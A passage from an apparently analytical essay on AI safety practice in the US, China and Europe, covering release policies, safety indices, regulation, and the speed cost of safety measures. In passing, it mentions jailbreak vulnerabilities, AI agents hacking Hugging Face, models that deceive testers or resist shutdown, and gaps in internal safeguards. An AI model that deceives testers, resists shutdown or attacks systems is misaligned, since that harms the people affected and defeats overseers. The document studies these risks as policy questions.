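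- L1: the model is less capable than the best open-weight model available. DeepSeek may publish it once it passes the usual safety tests.
- L2: the model equals or exceeds the best open-weight model but not the best closed ones. DeepSeek must do further analysis and strengthen its safeguards, and an internal ethics committee must approve publication of the weights.
- L3: the model equals or exceeds the best closed models. DeepSeek may publish the weights only if its tests show a sufficient margin of safety, and the committee must again approve.

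The ethics committee has at least seven members, drawn from management and from teams such as safety, law and product development. According to ChinaTechNews' *DeepSeek Isn't Ditching Open-Source AI* (2026), DeepSeek must approve a model separately for its own online service and for download, so a model that is safe enough to offer behind guardrails may still be refused for download. Separate approval addresses the weakness Concordia AI found.

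However, the tiers depend on what other companies have released. Suppose DeepSeek has a model that is better at hacking than any open-weight model. It belongs in L2 and needs the committee's approval. If Moonshot then releases an open-weight model that is even better at hacking, DeepSeek's model drops to L1 though it hasn't changed. This makes some sense, because a second dangerous model adds less risk when anyone can already download a more dangerous one. But it also means that one company's careless release automatically relaxes the conditions on another.

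The policy would have had little effect on V4 Pro. Concordia AI found the model less capable than the best open-weight models in every area, which would put it in L1 throughout. The stricter tiers will apply only when DeepSeek catches up with its Chinese competitors. Liu also doubts whether companies will keep such promises when they conflict with commercial interests.

American developers have been changing their practice too. Liu reports that Anthropic postponed the start of training for its next generation of models from November to January to allow more time for work on safeguards. This delay came before training began, whereas Tencent's system card and DeepSeek's committee impose conditions on a model that already exists.

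Research on AI safety in China has grown faster than the companies' disclosures. Concordia AI's *The State of AI Safety in China* (2024) counted nearly 15 Chinese papers a month on frontier safety in the six months before May 2024. Concordia AI's monthly count rose to about 36 by June 2025 and 57 by April 2026, according to EconoTimes' *China's AI Safety Output Rises, but Independent Funding Remains Unclear* (2026). Most of the research groups are at universities, so the papers show that China has people who could make its models safer, but they don't show that the developers are using this work.

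### Private tests and Western paperwork

A company may test a model without publishing a report. The Future of Life Institute acknowledges that it has trouble telling poor transparency from poor practice, and Chinese developers may have privately tested some of the 813 releases for which SemiAnalysis found no published report. They must also submit their registration tests to the Cyberspace Administration, which doesn't publish them.

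This explains less of the silence than it may seem to, because the registration tests don't cover biological weapons or loss of control. ChinAI also cites an interview with Zhang Linghan, who directs an AI governance institute at the China University of Political Science and Law. She says Chinese rules on frontier AI rely mainly on researchers' ethics and "timely reporting to the government", and don't require regular red-teaming, in which testers attack a model to find its faults. So if Chinese developers privately test for catastrophic risks, they mostly do it by choice.

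Some Chinese laboratories probably run safety tests that they don't publish, but a large hidden programme of such tests seems unlikely. The Asia Society's *Reporting Back from WAIC 2026* (2026), a field report from China's main AI conference, found that the leading Chinese laboratories generally treat safety as a matter of compliance rather than a research priority of their own. A company with that attitude has little reason to use scarce computing power on tests that no regulator requires. Several people told the Asia Society that American chip controls make this worse by leaving laboratories with less computing power for testing. These people have an interest in saying so because they want the controls lifted, but the claim is plausible. If they are right, controls meant to protect careful developers from a less careful rival also lead that rival to do less safety testing.

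Indices can also reward a company for taking part in Western institutions. The Future of Life Institute's indicators include whether a company has signed the EU's Code of Practice, whether it answered the institute's own survey, and whether it reports to a G7 scheme, although China isn't in the G7. The institute's *AI Safety Index Report Summer 2025* (2025) gave both Zhipu and DeepSeek failing grades, but cautioned that it scored companies on norms of self-governance and disclosure that are less prominent in China.

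The Future of Life Institute has tried to correct for this by giving its reviewers a summary of Chinese law. In the December edition of its *AI Safety Index* (2025), reviewers praised China's binding rules on labelling and incident reporting, which they thought made Chinese companies more accountable than Western ones on some indicators. Zhipu and DeepSeek rose to a D, but DeepSeek was back to an F by July 2026. DeepSeek had published no safety framework in that time, so the changes in its grade are probably due to the grading as well as the company.

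However, bias towards Western paperwork doesn't explain the gap in the 2026 scores. The G7, EU and survey indicators all fall under information sharing, one of the six areas. Without that area, the American average drops to about 1.7 and the Chinese average to about 0.7, so the gap is still roughly one point. The Chinese companies scored higher in information sharing than they did overall.

A better defence of the Chinese companies is that less capable models need fewer tests. V4 Pro can't attack a live target without help, so DeepSeek has less reason to prepare for that danger than Anthropic does. This could justify some of the difference in risk assessment. The defence is weaker for open-weight models, because users can remove the safeguards and add tools, and it will no longer hold if Chinese models catch up.

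The jailbreak findings hold up best against these objections because they don't depend on disclosure or paperwork. CAISI works for the American government and Concordia AI was paid by DeepSeek, yet both found DeepSeek's models vulnerable to deliberate attack. The difference in safety frameworks was also real in June, when every American company in the index had a written policy that outsiders could hold it to and none of the Chinese companies did. DeepSeek has since narrowed the gap. The leading American developers probably also test more thoroughly for catastrophic risks, though this is less certain. But none of this means that xAI is careful, and an American developer can point to a careless competitor in its own country.

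## Whether the political system explains the differences

Anthropic and xAI work under the same US constitution, courts and press, yet their AI Safety Index scores differ by more than the American and Chinese averages do. A country's form of government therefore can't fully explain how careful its developers are, but it might explain part of the gap between countries.

Some people think authoritarian states are careless because nobody can expose their mistakes. Others expect China's rulers to be strict, because they fear anything they don't control. Critics of American policy add that democracies can be lax too, since companies lobby against rules and one branch of government can block another.

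If a rival state is careless about AI safety because of its political system, bargaining with it is probably a waste of time. If the carelessness comes from the incentives of particular officials and companies, it could change within a year or two without a change of regime.

### Whether silence causes accidents

The usual example of authoritarian carelessness is the Chernobyl nuclear disaster of 1986. An essay from the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, attributes Chernobyl to a failure of simple safety measures and "authoritarian crisis bungling", and warns that China's hurry to develop AI could also lead to disaster (CNAS, 2023).

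In a democracy, an engineer who finds a fault that her manager would rather ignore can go to a reporter, a court or an opposition politician, which gives the manager a reason to fix it before she does so. Without those outlets, the fault may remain until it kills someone. In January 2020, police in Wuhan reprimanded a doctor, Li Wenliang, for warning colleagues about the disease that became known as Covid-19.

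But China has done well in some industries where this reasoning predicts disaster. The political scientist Jeffrey Ding told Schmidt Sciences, a philanthropy that supports his research, that China has a remarkable safety record in civil aviation and nuclear power. The US Federal Aviation Administration pointed to China as a model when it was helping India improve its air safety. India, a democracy with a lively press, suffered the Bhopal chemical disaster in 1984, so free speech alone doesn't prevent accidents.

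Staff in Chinese aviation were afraid to report mistakes, as the theory predicts. The United States addresses this problem by protecting people who report. According to Ding's early interviews, China instead increased the punishment for staying silent, and it too ended up with rigorous reporting. The economists Brandt and Rawski (2019) likewise count strong safety oversight among the surprising features of China's nuclear expansion, and they credit both international cooperation and improvements at home.

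These cases show that an authoritarian state can run a dangerous industry safely, but AI lacks some of the conditions that helped. Ding thinks international industry associations have a strong incentive to raise the standards of their weakest members, because one airline's crash damages the reputation of all airlines. A crash is also hard to hide, and everyone agrees on what a crash is. AI developers don't agree on what counts as an accident, and a model that deceives its testers leaves no visible damage.

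Studies of Chinese factories and coal mines have better statistics, and their results are less encouraging. *The Mortality Cost of Political Connections* (Fisman and Wang, 2015) compares worker deaths at Chinese companies with and without political connections. According to *The Mortality Cost of Political Connections in China*, the National Bureau of Economic Research's summary of their working paper, a company counted as connected if one of its top executives had held a high-level government post. From 2008 to 2013, connected companies had 0.084 deaths a year per 1,000 employees, compared with 0.024 at the others.

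Fisman and Wang also compared the same companies over time, since connected companies might simply do more dangerous work, and the pattern held. In their preferred estimate, connections are associated with a death rate two to three times as high. In years without deaths, connected companies also had fewer reports of major safety violations, which suggests that inspectors were lenient with them. The link between connections and deaths was weaker in provinces where safety regulators had to meet safety targets to win promotion.

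Collusion also seems to have made coal mines more dangerous. *Decentralization, Collusion, and Coal Mine Deaths* (Jia and Nie, 2017) found that death rates rose when Beijing handed control of mines to local governments. An earlier version, *Decentralization, Collusion and Coalmine Deaths* (Jia and Nie, 2011), used provincial data from 1995 to 2005 to compare the period of local control, 1998 to 2000, with the years of central control before and after. In Jia and Nie's model, local officials let mines use dangerous but profitable methods, but do so less when the media might expose them.

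Neither study compares China with a democracy, so neither can show that elections or a free press would have saved those workers. They do show that safety varied greatly under one regime, depending on whom the regulators had to please. Beijing could likewise tie officials' promotion to AI safety, but it would need a way to measure it. Inspectors can count mine deaths and try to reduce them every year, but AI developers may be careless for a long time before they cause a catastrophe that anyone could count.

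### What the Chinese Communist Party fears

The Chinese government's crackdown on technology companies in 2020 and 2021 showed how quickly it can restrain an industry. In November 2020, regulators stopped the stock market listing of Ant Group, Alibaba's financial affiliate, two days before trading was due to start. In April 2021, they fined Alibaba 18.2 billion yuan (about $2.8 billion) for abusing its market power. In July, they ordered app stores to remove the ride-hailing company Didi, days after it had listed in New York. That month the government also banned companies from tutoring children in core school subjects for profit, which wiped out much of a large industry.

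A government that can do this could presumably stop a dangerous AI project. But the crackdown targeted financial risk, monopoly power, control of data and the cost of education, so it is weak evidence of how the party would treat a model that resisted shutdown. Officials could also see a listing, an app or a tutoring centre, but to stop a dangerous training run they would first have to know that it was dangerous.

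Democratic governments can also halt a product. In June 2026 the Trump administration, without a new act of Congress, forced Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models. The cases differed more clearly in how openly people could object. American lawyers and journalists attacked the decision at once. In China, Ant's founder, Jack Ma, criticised financial regulators in a speech shortly before they stopped the company's listing, then disappeared from public view for almost three months.

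Fear does make the party strict about political speech. The China Media Project examined sample questions for testing chatbots, partly written by an organisation that helped draft the official standard. In the questions, advocacy of human rights counts as a possible threat to state power. The researchers also asked three Chinese models to recommend exchange programmes for preserving the culture of the Uyghurs, a mostly Muslim minority. Models from Zhipu and DeepSeek named none and praised the government's work instead. Alibaba's model named some but also promoted government initiatives. One question to three models is a small test, but the answers are what one would expect under the standard.

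The Chinese Communist Party could come to fear uncontrollable AI as much as it fears dissent. *How Some of China's Top AI Thinkers Built Their Own AI Safety Institute* (Singer, Elmgren and Guest, 2025) reports that the Politburo held a study session on AI in April 2025. The official summary warned of "unprecedented risks and challenges" and called for technical monitoring, risk warnings and emergency responses. The year before, Andrew Yao, one of China's most respected computer scientists, told a Shanghai conference that AI would eliminate humanity if people did nothing.

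But the party also wants growth. Singer and colleagues describe a shift by 2023 from policing content towards promoting innovation, as China tried to revive its economy after the Covid-19 lockdowns. They think a serious AI incident could quickly reverse this shift. A government that can tighten its rules overnight can loosen them just as fast, so the capacity China showed in 2021 is better evidence of sudden changes to come than of lasting strictness.

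### Ministries, cities and companies in China

A party that feared losing control of AI might be expected to put someone in charge of testing for it, and China hasn't done so. The Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap*, written after the May 2026 summit between Trump and Xi, describes how several agencies divide the work:

- The Cyberspace Administration controls online content and registers chatbots. Its director is also a deputy head of the party's Propaganda Department.
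- The industry ministry sets technical standards and promotes the companies that must meet them.
- The National Development and Reform Commission, the state planning agency, coordinates investment and data centres.
- The security ministries and the army handle hacking and military risks.
- The foreign ministry speaks for China abroad but can't direct the others.

The Asia Society calls the result an "expertise-authority gap" because the people who can order changes to a frontier model are not the people who know how to test it.

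The China AI Safety and Development Association (CnAISDA) might have closed this gap. It launched in Paris in February 2025 as China's counterpart to the British and American AI safety institutes, but Singer and colleagues found that it was a network of existing organisations with no visible staff, research teams or budget of its own. Britain's institute started with £50 million a year and has more than 100 staff. CnAISDA's main purpose is to represent China in international discussions, and it doesn't test models, although some of its members do. Its website was only in English, and its Chinese name puts "development" before "safety", the reverse of the English order.

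Because CnAISDA is a network, the government did not have to choose among the rival groups in Beijing and Shanghai that wanted to become the national institute, but this structure also left unclear which ministry CnAISDA answered to. AI Frontiers' *Is China Serious About AI Safety?*, from October 2025, says an official from the planning commission had publicly confirmed the government's support. In 2026, however, the Asia Society found no body with both the skill and the power to judge frontier risks. CnAISDA is better evidence of what China's leading scientists want than of what its companies are required to do.

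Local governments have their own reasons to be lenient. In March 2025, state-backed funds in Hangzhou, Zhuhai and Chengdu invested in Zhipu. A city that owns part of an AI company profits from its success but bears only a small part of any harm the company's models cause elsewhere. Local officials who tolerated dangerous coal mines were in a similar position. Companies send their chatbot test results to the Cyberspace Administration's local office first, but nobody has shown that these offices are lenient with favoured local companies. A city also has much less to gain from letting a chatbot insult the party than from letting a mine neglect safety.

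The companies usually defer to regulators, since they need approval for each new public chatbot. They also help write the rules. According to the China Media Project, 10 of the 17 companies that signed China's voluntary safety commitments in December 2024 contributed to the standard for testing chatbots. This makes Chinese practice unusually easy for regulators to change. If the Cyberspace Administration added tests for biological weapons or loss of control to its standard, companies would probably start running them within months, without the lawsuits and lobbying that a similar American rule would provoke.

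### Lobbying, lawsuits and state legislatures in the United States

American democracy once allowed a closed group to control nuclear power. *Uranium Triangle* (2022) describes the group as electric utilities, the Atomic Energy Commission and a joint committee of Congress. New campaign groups and ambitious politicians broke it up in the 1970s. The openness of the American system eventually made this possible, but it took decades, while AI developers release new models every few months.

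AI companies and their investors have had some success in weakening safety laws. California's legislature passed SB 1047, a testing bill that Andreessen Horowitz opposed, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in September 2024 after heavy lobbying from the industry. A year later he signed SB 53, which relies much more on disclosure. New York also softened its law before it was final. In August 2025, Andreessen Horowitz, OpenAI's president Greg Brockman and others launched a political fund with more than $100 million to oppose candidates who favoured strict AI rules. Anthropic, by contrast, endorsed SB 53.

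The division of power in the United States has both blocked AI rules and protected them. Congress hasn't passed a law on frontier models, but it has also failed to stop states from passing their own. In July 2025, the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ban on state AI laws from a budget bill. In December, President Trump ordered the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge such laws in court. If the country had a single national legislature and no states, it might have no statute on catastrophic AI risks.

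Lawsuits give companies another reason to be careful, mainly after someone has been harmed. In August 2025 the parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old who had killed himself after long conversations with ChatGPT, sued OpenAI. The company introduced parental controls the next month. A court can also force a company to hand over internal documents it would never have published. But damages are a weak deterrent against a catastrophe that would cost many times what the company owns, since it can't pay more than it has.

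Employees can object before anything goes wrong. In 2024, former OpenAI staff revealed that the company had made departing employees choose between their shares and the right to criticise it, and OpenAI dropped the condition. Thirteen current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind then published a letter asking for a right to warn the public about risks. But staff don't always push for caution. When OpenAI's board dismissed Sam Altman in November 2023, more than 700 of about 770 employees threatened to leave unless he returned. Many of them held shares that the crisis had put at risk.

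The American government also has a gap between expertise and authority. CAISI has more experience testing frontier models than any other federal body, but companies cooperate with it voluntarily, and it can't stop a release. The Asia Society reports that the White House pushed out CAISI's new head, the researcher Collin Burns, four days after he started in April 2026, because he had worked for Anthropic. In June, officials reportedly told CAISI to pause publishing its evaluations. The pause was either short or selective, since CAISI published results on China's Kimi K3 with British testers in July.

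Neither the American nor the Chinese government has an independent body that can both test a frontier model and block it. Regime type does not easily explain this similarity. A simpler explanation is that both governments want to lead in AI and neither wants to give a safety agency the power to interfere.

### Strict law and a careless developer in Europe

The French company Mistral is subject to the EU's AI Act, yet it came last in the Future of Life Institute's index, which counts against the view that democracy and strict law produce careful developers. Part of the explanation is that the institute collected its evidence before the European Commission could impose fines. Mistral's models are also less capable than the leading American models, so the company has fewer dangerous capabilities to test for. The EU's Code of Practice, which Mistral signed, requires companies to send their safety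 documents to a regulator, which does little to raise a score based mainly on what they publish.

Politics probably matters as well. In November 2023, France, Germany and Italy proposed replacing binding rules on general-purpose models with codes of conduct. Mistral had lobbied for lighter rules, and one of its advisers, Cédric O, had been France's digital minister. The EU kept binding rules, perhaps because most of the affected companies were American. The French government wanted a national champion, much as a Chinese city wants to keep its AI company, and a government that benefits from a developer's success has less reason to insist on costly tests.

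Mistral's score after a year or two of enforcement will be a better test. If Mistral still publishes no safety framework and the Commission does nothing, Europe's law will look much weaker in practice than its text suggests. A marked improvement in the score would suggest that enforcement matters more than the form of government.

### Promises that outsiders can check

A developer can be careful without being able to prove it. Suppose an American official thinks there is a 50% chance that a Chinese company tests its models properly. If the company announces that it does, the official should still think the chance is 50%, because a careless company would announce the same thing. Now suppose outside inspectors give the company a test that careful companies pass 90% of the time and careless ones pass 20% of the time. If the company passes, the official should raise the estimate to about 82%,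 because 0.45 ÷ (0.45 + 0.10) ≈ 0.82. If the company passes but keeps the result secret, the official learns nothing, even though the models are just as safe.

Official statements are therefore weak evidence. MIRI's *Promising Signals on AI Governance from China* (2026) collects many of them, including the foreign ministry's call in 2023 to use AI technologies "to prevent AI risks". Such statements show that Chinese officials know about the problem and can discuss it openly, but a government that meant to do nothing could have issued most of them.

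China's voluntary commitments have a poor record so far. AI Frontiers reported in October 2025 that no Chinese signatory of the Seoul commitments had fulfilled them, though Western compliance was also patchy. DeepSeek was missing from the second round of China's domestic commitments in July 2025. Chinese journalists might not be able to report that a company had broken its commitments, so outsiders can't treat the absence of a scandal as evidence that companies are complying.

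American promises are easier to check than Chinese ones but may not last. SB 53, for example, makes it illegal for a large developer to lie about following its safety framework. But a new president can abandon his predecessor's policy in a day, as Trump did with Biden's executive order. Foreign governments can't count on continuity either. American and Chinese officials held a first dialogue on AI in Geneva in May 2024, but it didn't continue under the next administration. The Asia Society blames this mainly on the choice of participants, who were diplomats and White House staff without the technical knowledge or authority to make the dialogue work. Xi doesn't face elections and could in principle keep a promise for longer, but outsiders would have more trouble finding out whether he had.

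Open weights partly reverse the American advantage. CAISI could download DeepSeek's models and test them without asking anyone, while a Chinese laboratory can't download Claude or GPT-6.2. Outsiders can therefore check the behaviour of many Chinese models more thoroughly than that of the best American ones. But they can't tell from the weights what a developer tested before release or what it is running internally.

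The American government also keeps some of its most serious safety work secret. According to the Asia Society, the National Nuclear Security Administration and the national laboratories have tested Anthropic's models in a top-secret setting since April 2024 to see whether they could help people acquire nuclear weapons. The government has also classified its newer hacking benchmark to avoid revealing its own offensive and defensive capabilities. There are good reasons for this secrecy, but an official in Beijing could easily conclude that an AI company working in secret with the agency that maintains America's nuclear weapons is doing military work. The Asia Society thinks such close cooperation already reinforces Beijing's belief that American AI laboratories are becoming part of the national security state.

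In *A Path Forward on AI Safety for the United States and China* (2026), Matt Sheehan, who studies Chinese AI at the Carnegie Endowment, expects that leaders in both countries who lack information will assume the other side is sacrificing safety to win. He recommends regular talks that don't depend on trust. If Chinese officials said they were testing for a danger, the Americans wouldn't have to take their word for it, because detailed questions would soon reveal whether the Chinese had thought seriously about how to test. Sheehan acknowledges that this wouldn't guarantee that they would act. The experts best able to answer such questions also lack the authority to commit their government.

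After Chernobyl, nuclear plant operators formed the World Association of Nuclear Operators, which lets them check each other's safety practices without making everything public. Ding told Schmidt Sciences that operators of a badly run plant are more willing to share safety data when only other operators will see it, and that private shaming by peers seems to work better in such industries than public shaming. A similar association for AI could let American and Chinese specialists examine each other's testing methods while keeping dangerous details from everyone else.

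It would need specialists from both countries to meet, and the US government has made that difficult. The Asia Society says that American officials, including those from CAISI, haven't engaged seriously with China's AI safety researchers. The US government has also put one of CnAISDA's main members, the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence, on a trade blacklist. When Chinese researchers say they can't judge a model's safety without access to it, people in Washington can easily take this as a request for American technology.

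## How much speed safety constraints cost

A developer that skips safety work gets ahead of one that does it only if the work takes time, and some kinds take far more than others. A company that tests a finished model for a month before selling it loses a month of sales. If it gives a tenth of its chips to safety research, it has fewer left for improving the next model. If it removes dangerous material from its training data, the model may lose a useful ability along with the harmful one.

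Using chips for safety work or leaving abilities out of a model can slow progress towards AGI directly. Delaying a release mainly slows sales, because a company's researchers can use a finished model to build the next one while testers are still examining it.

### Delays before release

In three older cases, developers waited months to release a finished model. OpenAI finished training GPT-4 in August 2022 and released it the following March, after six months of work on making it safer. Google launched its Bard chatbot in the United States and Britain in March 2023 but waited until July to offer it in the EU, where Ireland's data protection regulator had raised questions about privacy. Baidu had a similar wait with ERNIE Bot in China.

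None of these delays stopped research. OpenAI's staff were using GPT-4 for programming before the public could. This now happens on a larger scale. Brinton calculates in *If it's not safe for the public* that from February to September 2026, the models most Anthropic employees could use were on average about five points ahead of the company's public models on a capability index. The average lead rises to 5.4 points if it includes the weeks when the government had forced Anthropic's best models off the market.

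Delaying a release costs a company revenue that it could spend on chips. Kahn (2026) reported in August that Anthropic was on course for $65 billion in annual revenue, or about $1.25 billion a week. A week's delay costs much less than that because customers keep paying for the old model, but a company whose products fell months behind its competitors' would eventually have less to spend on research.

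Withholding a model from the public may even speed up research. Patel (2026) points out in *Anthropic & OpenAI should release their secret internal models* that a public release takes a lot of work on misuse filters, user interfaces, cloud partnerships and legal questions. A company that keeps the model to itself can put that effort into the next one. Patel would therefore bar companies from using a model for AI research until the public has had it for at least 90 days.

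The tests that disrupt researchers' work least may also miss some of the worst dangers. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) reports that, until recently, outsiders often tested only the final version of a model, shortly before its release. Apollo, which tests models for deception, says such tests could not have caught the problem behind the attack on Hugging Face, because the problem arose much earlier in development. Catching it would have required checks on models in use inside the company. Those checks can disrupt researchers' work, and companies have often not used them. Gioino's *'We can't trust them completely'* (2026) quotes the researchers Alan Chan and Sam Manning as saying that many times "internal safeguards have not been deployed".

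### Kimi K3.1 Pro and missing abilities

When Moonshot announced Kimi K3.1 Pro in October 2026, it published an unusually clear measurement of what it gave up for safety. The company had noticed the model getting better at hacking during training, though nobody had set out to teach it to hack. Maier (2026), in *Kimi K3.1 Pro*, explains that the skill came from security material in the general training data and security tasks in the model's practice exercises. Moonshot removed both and kept the general coding tasks.

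It then compared the released model with a version trained with the material left in. Each had three attempts to exploit recently disclosed flaws in real software, such as the Linux kernel, with the usual defences switched on. The version trained with the material solved 90.5% of the tasks, and the released model solved 81%. Constantin (2026) reported in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* that the previous model, Kimi K3, had solved 33.3%. Removing the material therefore cancelled only about a sixth of the new model's improvement at hacking.

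The model was still a strong programmer after the cuts. On Terminal-Bench 4.0, a test of coding agents, it scored 65.7%, just behind Claude Opus 5.5 and ahead of GPT-6 Astra at 58.2%. But this score is only for the released version, so it doesn't show whether the cuts made the model worse at coding. The uncut version might have scored higher, since finding a flaw to exploit it is much like finding one to fix it.

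Even if the cuts weakened the model's coding, they didn't necessarily slow Moonshot's research. The company trained the uncut version, so its researchers could use that one and leave the weaker one to the public. Removing an ability slows a developer only if the developer also goes without it. Moonshot's restraint therefore meant giving up less than it seems, though the company did lose some ground to a competitor. DeepSeek reports that its V4.1-Flash, another open-weight model, scored 85.7% on the same test.

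Moonshot said it didn't want to publish weights that would "extend the absolute frontier of cyber capability". It may also have had legal reasons. According to AsiaOne's *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model* (2026), China had proposed export controls a week earlier that would cover AI technology for generating malware.

Teaching a model to refuse dangerous requests is a different kind of constraint, because the model keeps the skill but is less likely to use it. Researchers call any resulting loss of ability an "alignment tax". OpenAI's GPT-4 technical report found almost none on a set of exams. The model averaged 73.7% before training on human feedback, which, among other things, taught it to refuse some requests, and 74.0% afterwards. Exams don't test every ability, and a 2023 model is weak evidence about today's agents.

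Kimi K3's lack of refusals doesn't seem to have made it better at hacking. According to NIST, the American standards agency that includes CAISI, the model's safeguards didn't stop it from attempting cyberattacks in the British and American tests. It still completed far fewer steps of a simulated attack than the best American models.

### Chips and time spent on safety

Chips that run safety experiments can't train a stronger model at the same time. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026), by Texas A&M University economist Li Gan, offers a way to estimate how much this slows AI development. It models the period between an AI that can automate machine-learning engineering and one that surpasses human experts in every field. In Gan's model, a laboratory at full speed uses 50% of its computing power to make its AI more capable, 5% for safety and 45% to serve customers, and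 gets through the period in 18 months.

In the model, the pace of research grows with the square root of the computing power behind it, so four times the chips make research twice as fast. AI systems also speed up research as they improve, and the laboratory's stock of chips doubles every six months. If x is the share of computing power that goes to capability research, the period lasts

T = 12 × log₂(1 + 1.83 × √(0.5/x)) months.

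With a share of 50%, this gives 18 months. Halving the share to 25% gives 22.1 months, only about four months more, partly because a slower laboratory has more chips by the time it reaches each later stage. If the laboratory instead doubles its safety spending from 5% to 10% and takes the extra chips from capability research, the period lasts about 18.6 months, roughly two and a half weeks longer. If it takes the chips from customers, it loses revenue but no research time.

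These numbers come from an illustrative scenario, and Gan assumed the 5% safety share rather than measuring it. In July 2023 OpenAI pledged a much larger share, a fifth of the computing power it had secured by then, to research on controlling superhuman AI, but it disbanded the team responsible less than a year later. A company that expected safety research to delay it by only a few days would have had little reason to skimp on it, unless it thought those days mattered or that it could earn more by using the chips for customers.

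Stopping work altogether slows a company more. OpenAI paused training for two weeks after its agents hacked Hugging Face, according to Kahn. But carelessness caused that pause, so better controls might have prevented it. Extra time also doesn't make AI safer by itself. When Anthropic temporarily changed its pace, the former OpenAI employee Steven Adler told Fortune (2026) that companies needed to use the extra time to build "serious preventative controls", which still seemed to be missing.

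### How long a lead lasts

Suppose an American developer is 13 weeks ahead of a Chinese one, and both take the same time to build each new generation of models. The American developer then adopts a constraint that delays its research by two weeks per generation, while its rival adopts none. The lead shrinks to 11 weeks after one generation and nine after two, and it disappears during the seventh.

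If the constraint delays only the release, the lead in public models drops to 11 weeks and stays there. The delays don't accumulate because the developer still starts work on each later generation on the original date. The table shows the same calculation for leads of three and eight months, the ends of the range for late 2026, and for a constraint that causes a longer delay.

| Lead at the start | Cost per generation | If the constraint slows research | If it delays only release |
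|---|---|---|---|
| 13 weeks | 2 weeks | Lead gone in generation 7 | Lead in public models stays at 11 weeks |
| 13 weeks | 6 weeks | Lead gone in generation 3 | Stays at 7 weeks |
| 35 weeks | 2 weeks | Lead gone in generation 18 | Stays at 33 weeks |
| 35 weeks | 6 weeks | Lead gone in generation 6 | Stays at 29 weeks |

With three generations a year, the constraint that causes the shorter delay would use up the shorter lead in a little over two years, and the one that causes the longer delay would do so within a year. So a delay of a few weeks can be manageable or can eliminate the developer's lead, depending on how often it recurs and what it interrupts.

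Some waiting periods do interrupt research. *Delaying Internal Deployments Until After X Days of Safety Testing* (annawang, 2026) distinguishes rules that block a model's public release from rules that block its use inside the company or the training of later versions. It proposes blocking internal use, except for safety testing, for 10 days at first and perhaps 90 eventually. Training could continue during the delay.

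How much this would slow development depends on how much AI systems contribute to AI research. METR, an evaluation group, spent 11 weeks examining Anthropic's data and interviewing its staff for its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). According to Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026), METR found that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as before, and tentatively attributed 80% of the acceleration to help from AI. The estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times the earlier pace, depending on the analysis, and drops to 1.4 if models from other companies are included. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, so outsiders can't check it.

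In his November essay, Amodei proposed that companies wait 60 to 90 days before using a much more capable model to improve later ones, and Anthropic committed to trying a 14-day wait. *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* (Gould and Bostock, 2026) uses a model of AI progress from the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, to estimate the effect. It estimates that a 60-day wait would delay superintelligence by 126 days, and a 14-day wait by 37. Both delays are longer than a single wait because the wait applies repeatedly, but much shorter than the sum of all the waits because researchers can keep working with the previous model, which is only slightly worse.

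*Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”* (Lifland, 2026) gives similar estimates from the AI Futures Project itself. It estimates that a wait of 60 to 90 days would delay the full automation of AI research by about two months, and the automation of nearly all white-collar work by three and a half to five months. Both sets of estimates rely on the same group's modelling, so their agreement is weaker evidence than if they were independent. Lifland also stresses how uncertain his are.

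If these estimates are right, a 60-day wait that applied only to American developers would use up a three-month lead but only about half of an eight-month one. A 14-day wait would fit within either lead. This makes Anthropic's commitment fairly safe for the company, but also limits what it can achieve.

Postponing a training run slows AI progress far less if researchers keep working, because they can improve their methods while they wait and use them in the run. Lifland's modelling suggests that a six-week delay to pretraining, the stage in which a model learns from a large body of text, puts off dangerous capabilities by only two or three days, though he thinks this estimate is slightly too low. A cap on the computing power that companies use for AI research would slow them immediately. In *Comparing AI R&D compute caps and deployment lags*, elifland and romeo (2026) would ideally combine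 a cap with waits, whose benefits come later.

### Chips, money and copying

Safety work slows a developer much less than a shortage of chips does. In Gan's model, a developer that moves a tenth of its research computing power to safety keeps about 95% of its pace, while a developer with a seventh of its competitor's computing power moves at only about 38% of the competitor's pace. The seven-to-one ratio is Dan Wang's estimate of the American advantage over China as a whole, so it is only a rough guide to any pair of companies. Still, a Chinese laboratory that dropped all its safety work would make up very little of the gap.

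This makes chips a more plausible limit on Chinese developers than safety rules, and gives those developers a strong reason to get more chips. According to Constantin, the White House accused Moonshot in July of using banned Nvidia chips. Money is another plausible limit, since Anthropic's expected revenue for one year is larger than Alibaba's planned investment in AI over three years.

Talented researchers can make up for some missing chips. Moonshot changed the architecture, training methods and data mix for Kimi K3, and raised its scaling efficiency to about 2.5 times that of the previous generation, according to Beijing Municipal Government's *Beijing-Based Enterprise Releases World's Largest Open-Source LLM*. The company could therefore get the same result with roughly 40% of the computing power, and the savings from one advance of that size would support a great deal of safety research.

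Distillation can save even more, because a developer that trains on a stronger model's answers doesn't have to discover how to produce good ones itself. In the paper on its R1 model, DeepSeek trained a smaller Qwen model on about 800,000 examples prepared with R1's help, and the trained model solved 72.6% of the problems in a hard American school mathematics contest. The same starting model solved 47% after learning by trial and error without R1's answers.

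A follower can also copy without collecting answers from a competitor's model. It can read published papers, hire a competitor's staff, or learn from a rival's product that an approach works without repeating the failed experiments. None of this requires the follower to be careless. A Chinese laboratory could test every model for months and still stay close behind by copying quickly.

Copying also makes the lead in the worked example last longer. If the American developer loses two weeks per generation, and a rival that depends on its models loses one week as a result, the lead shrinks by one week per generation instead of two, so it lasts twice as long. Release delays might even protect the lead, because rivals can't distil a model until they can use it. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* suggests distillation as a reason Kimi K3 is weak at hacking. That would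 make sense if American companies' restrictions on hacking left Moonshot with less to copy, but the weakness could equally reflect a lack of chips or interest.

### Whether safety pays for itself

The three companies at the top of the Future of Life Institute's safety index also make the most capable American models. This shows at least that a company can do more safety work than its competitors and still make some of the most capable models.

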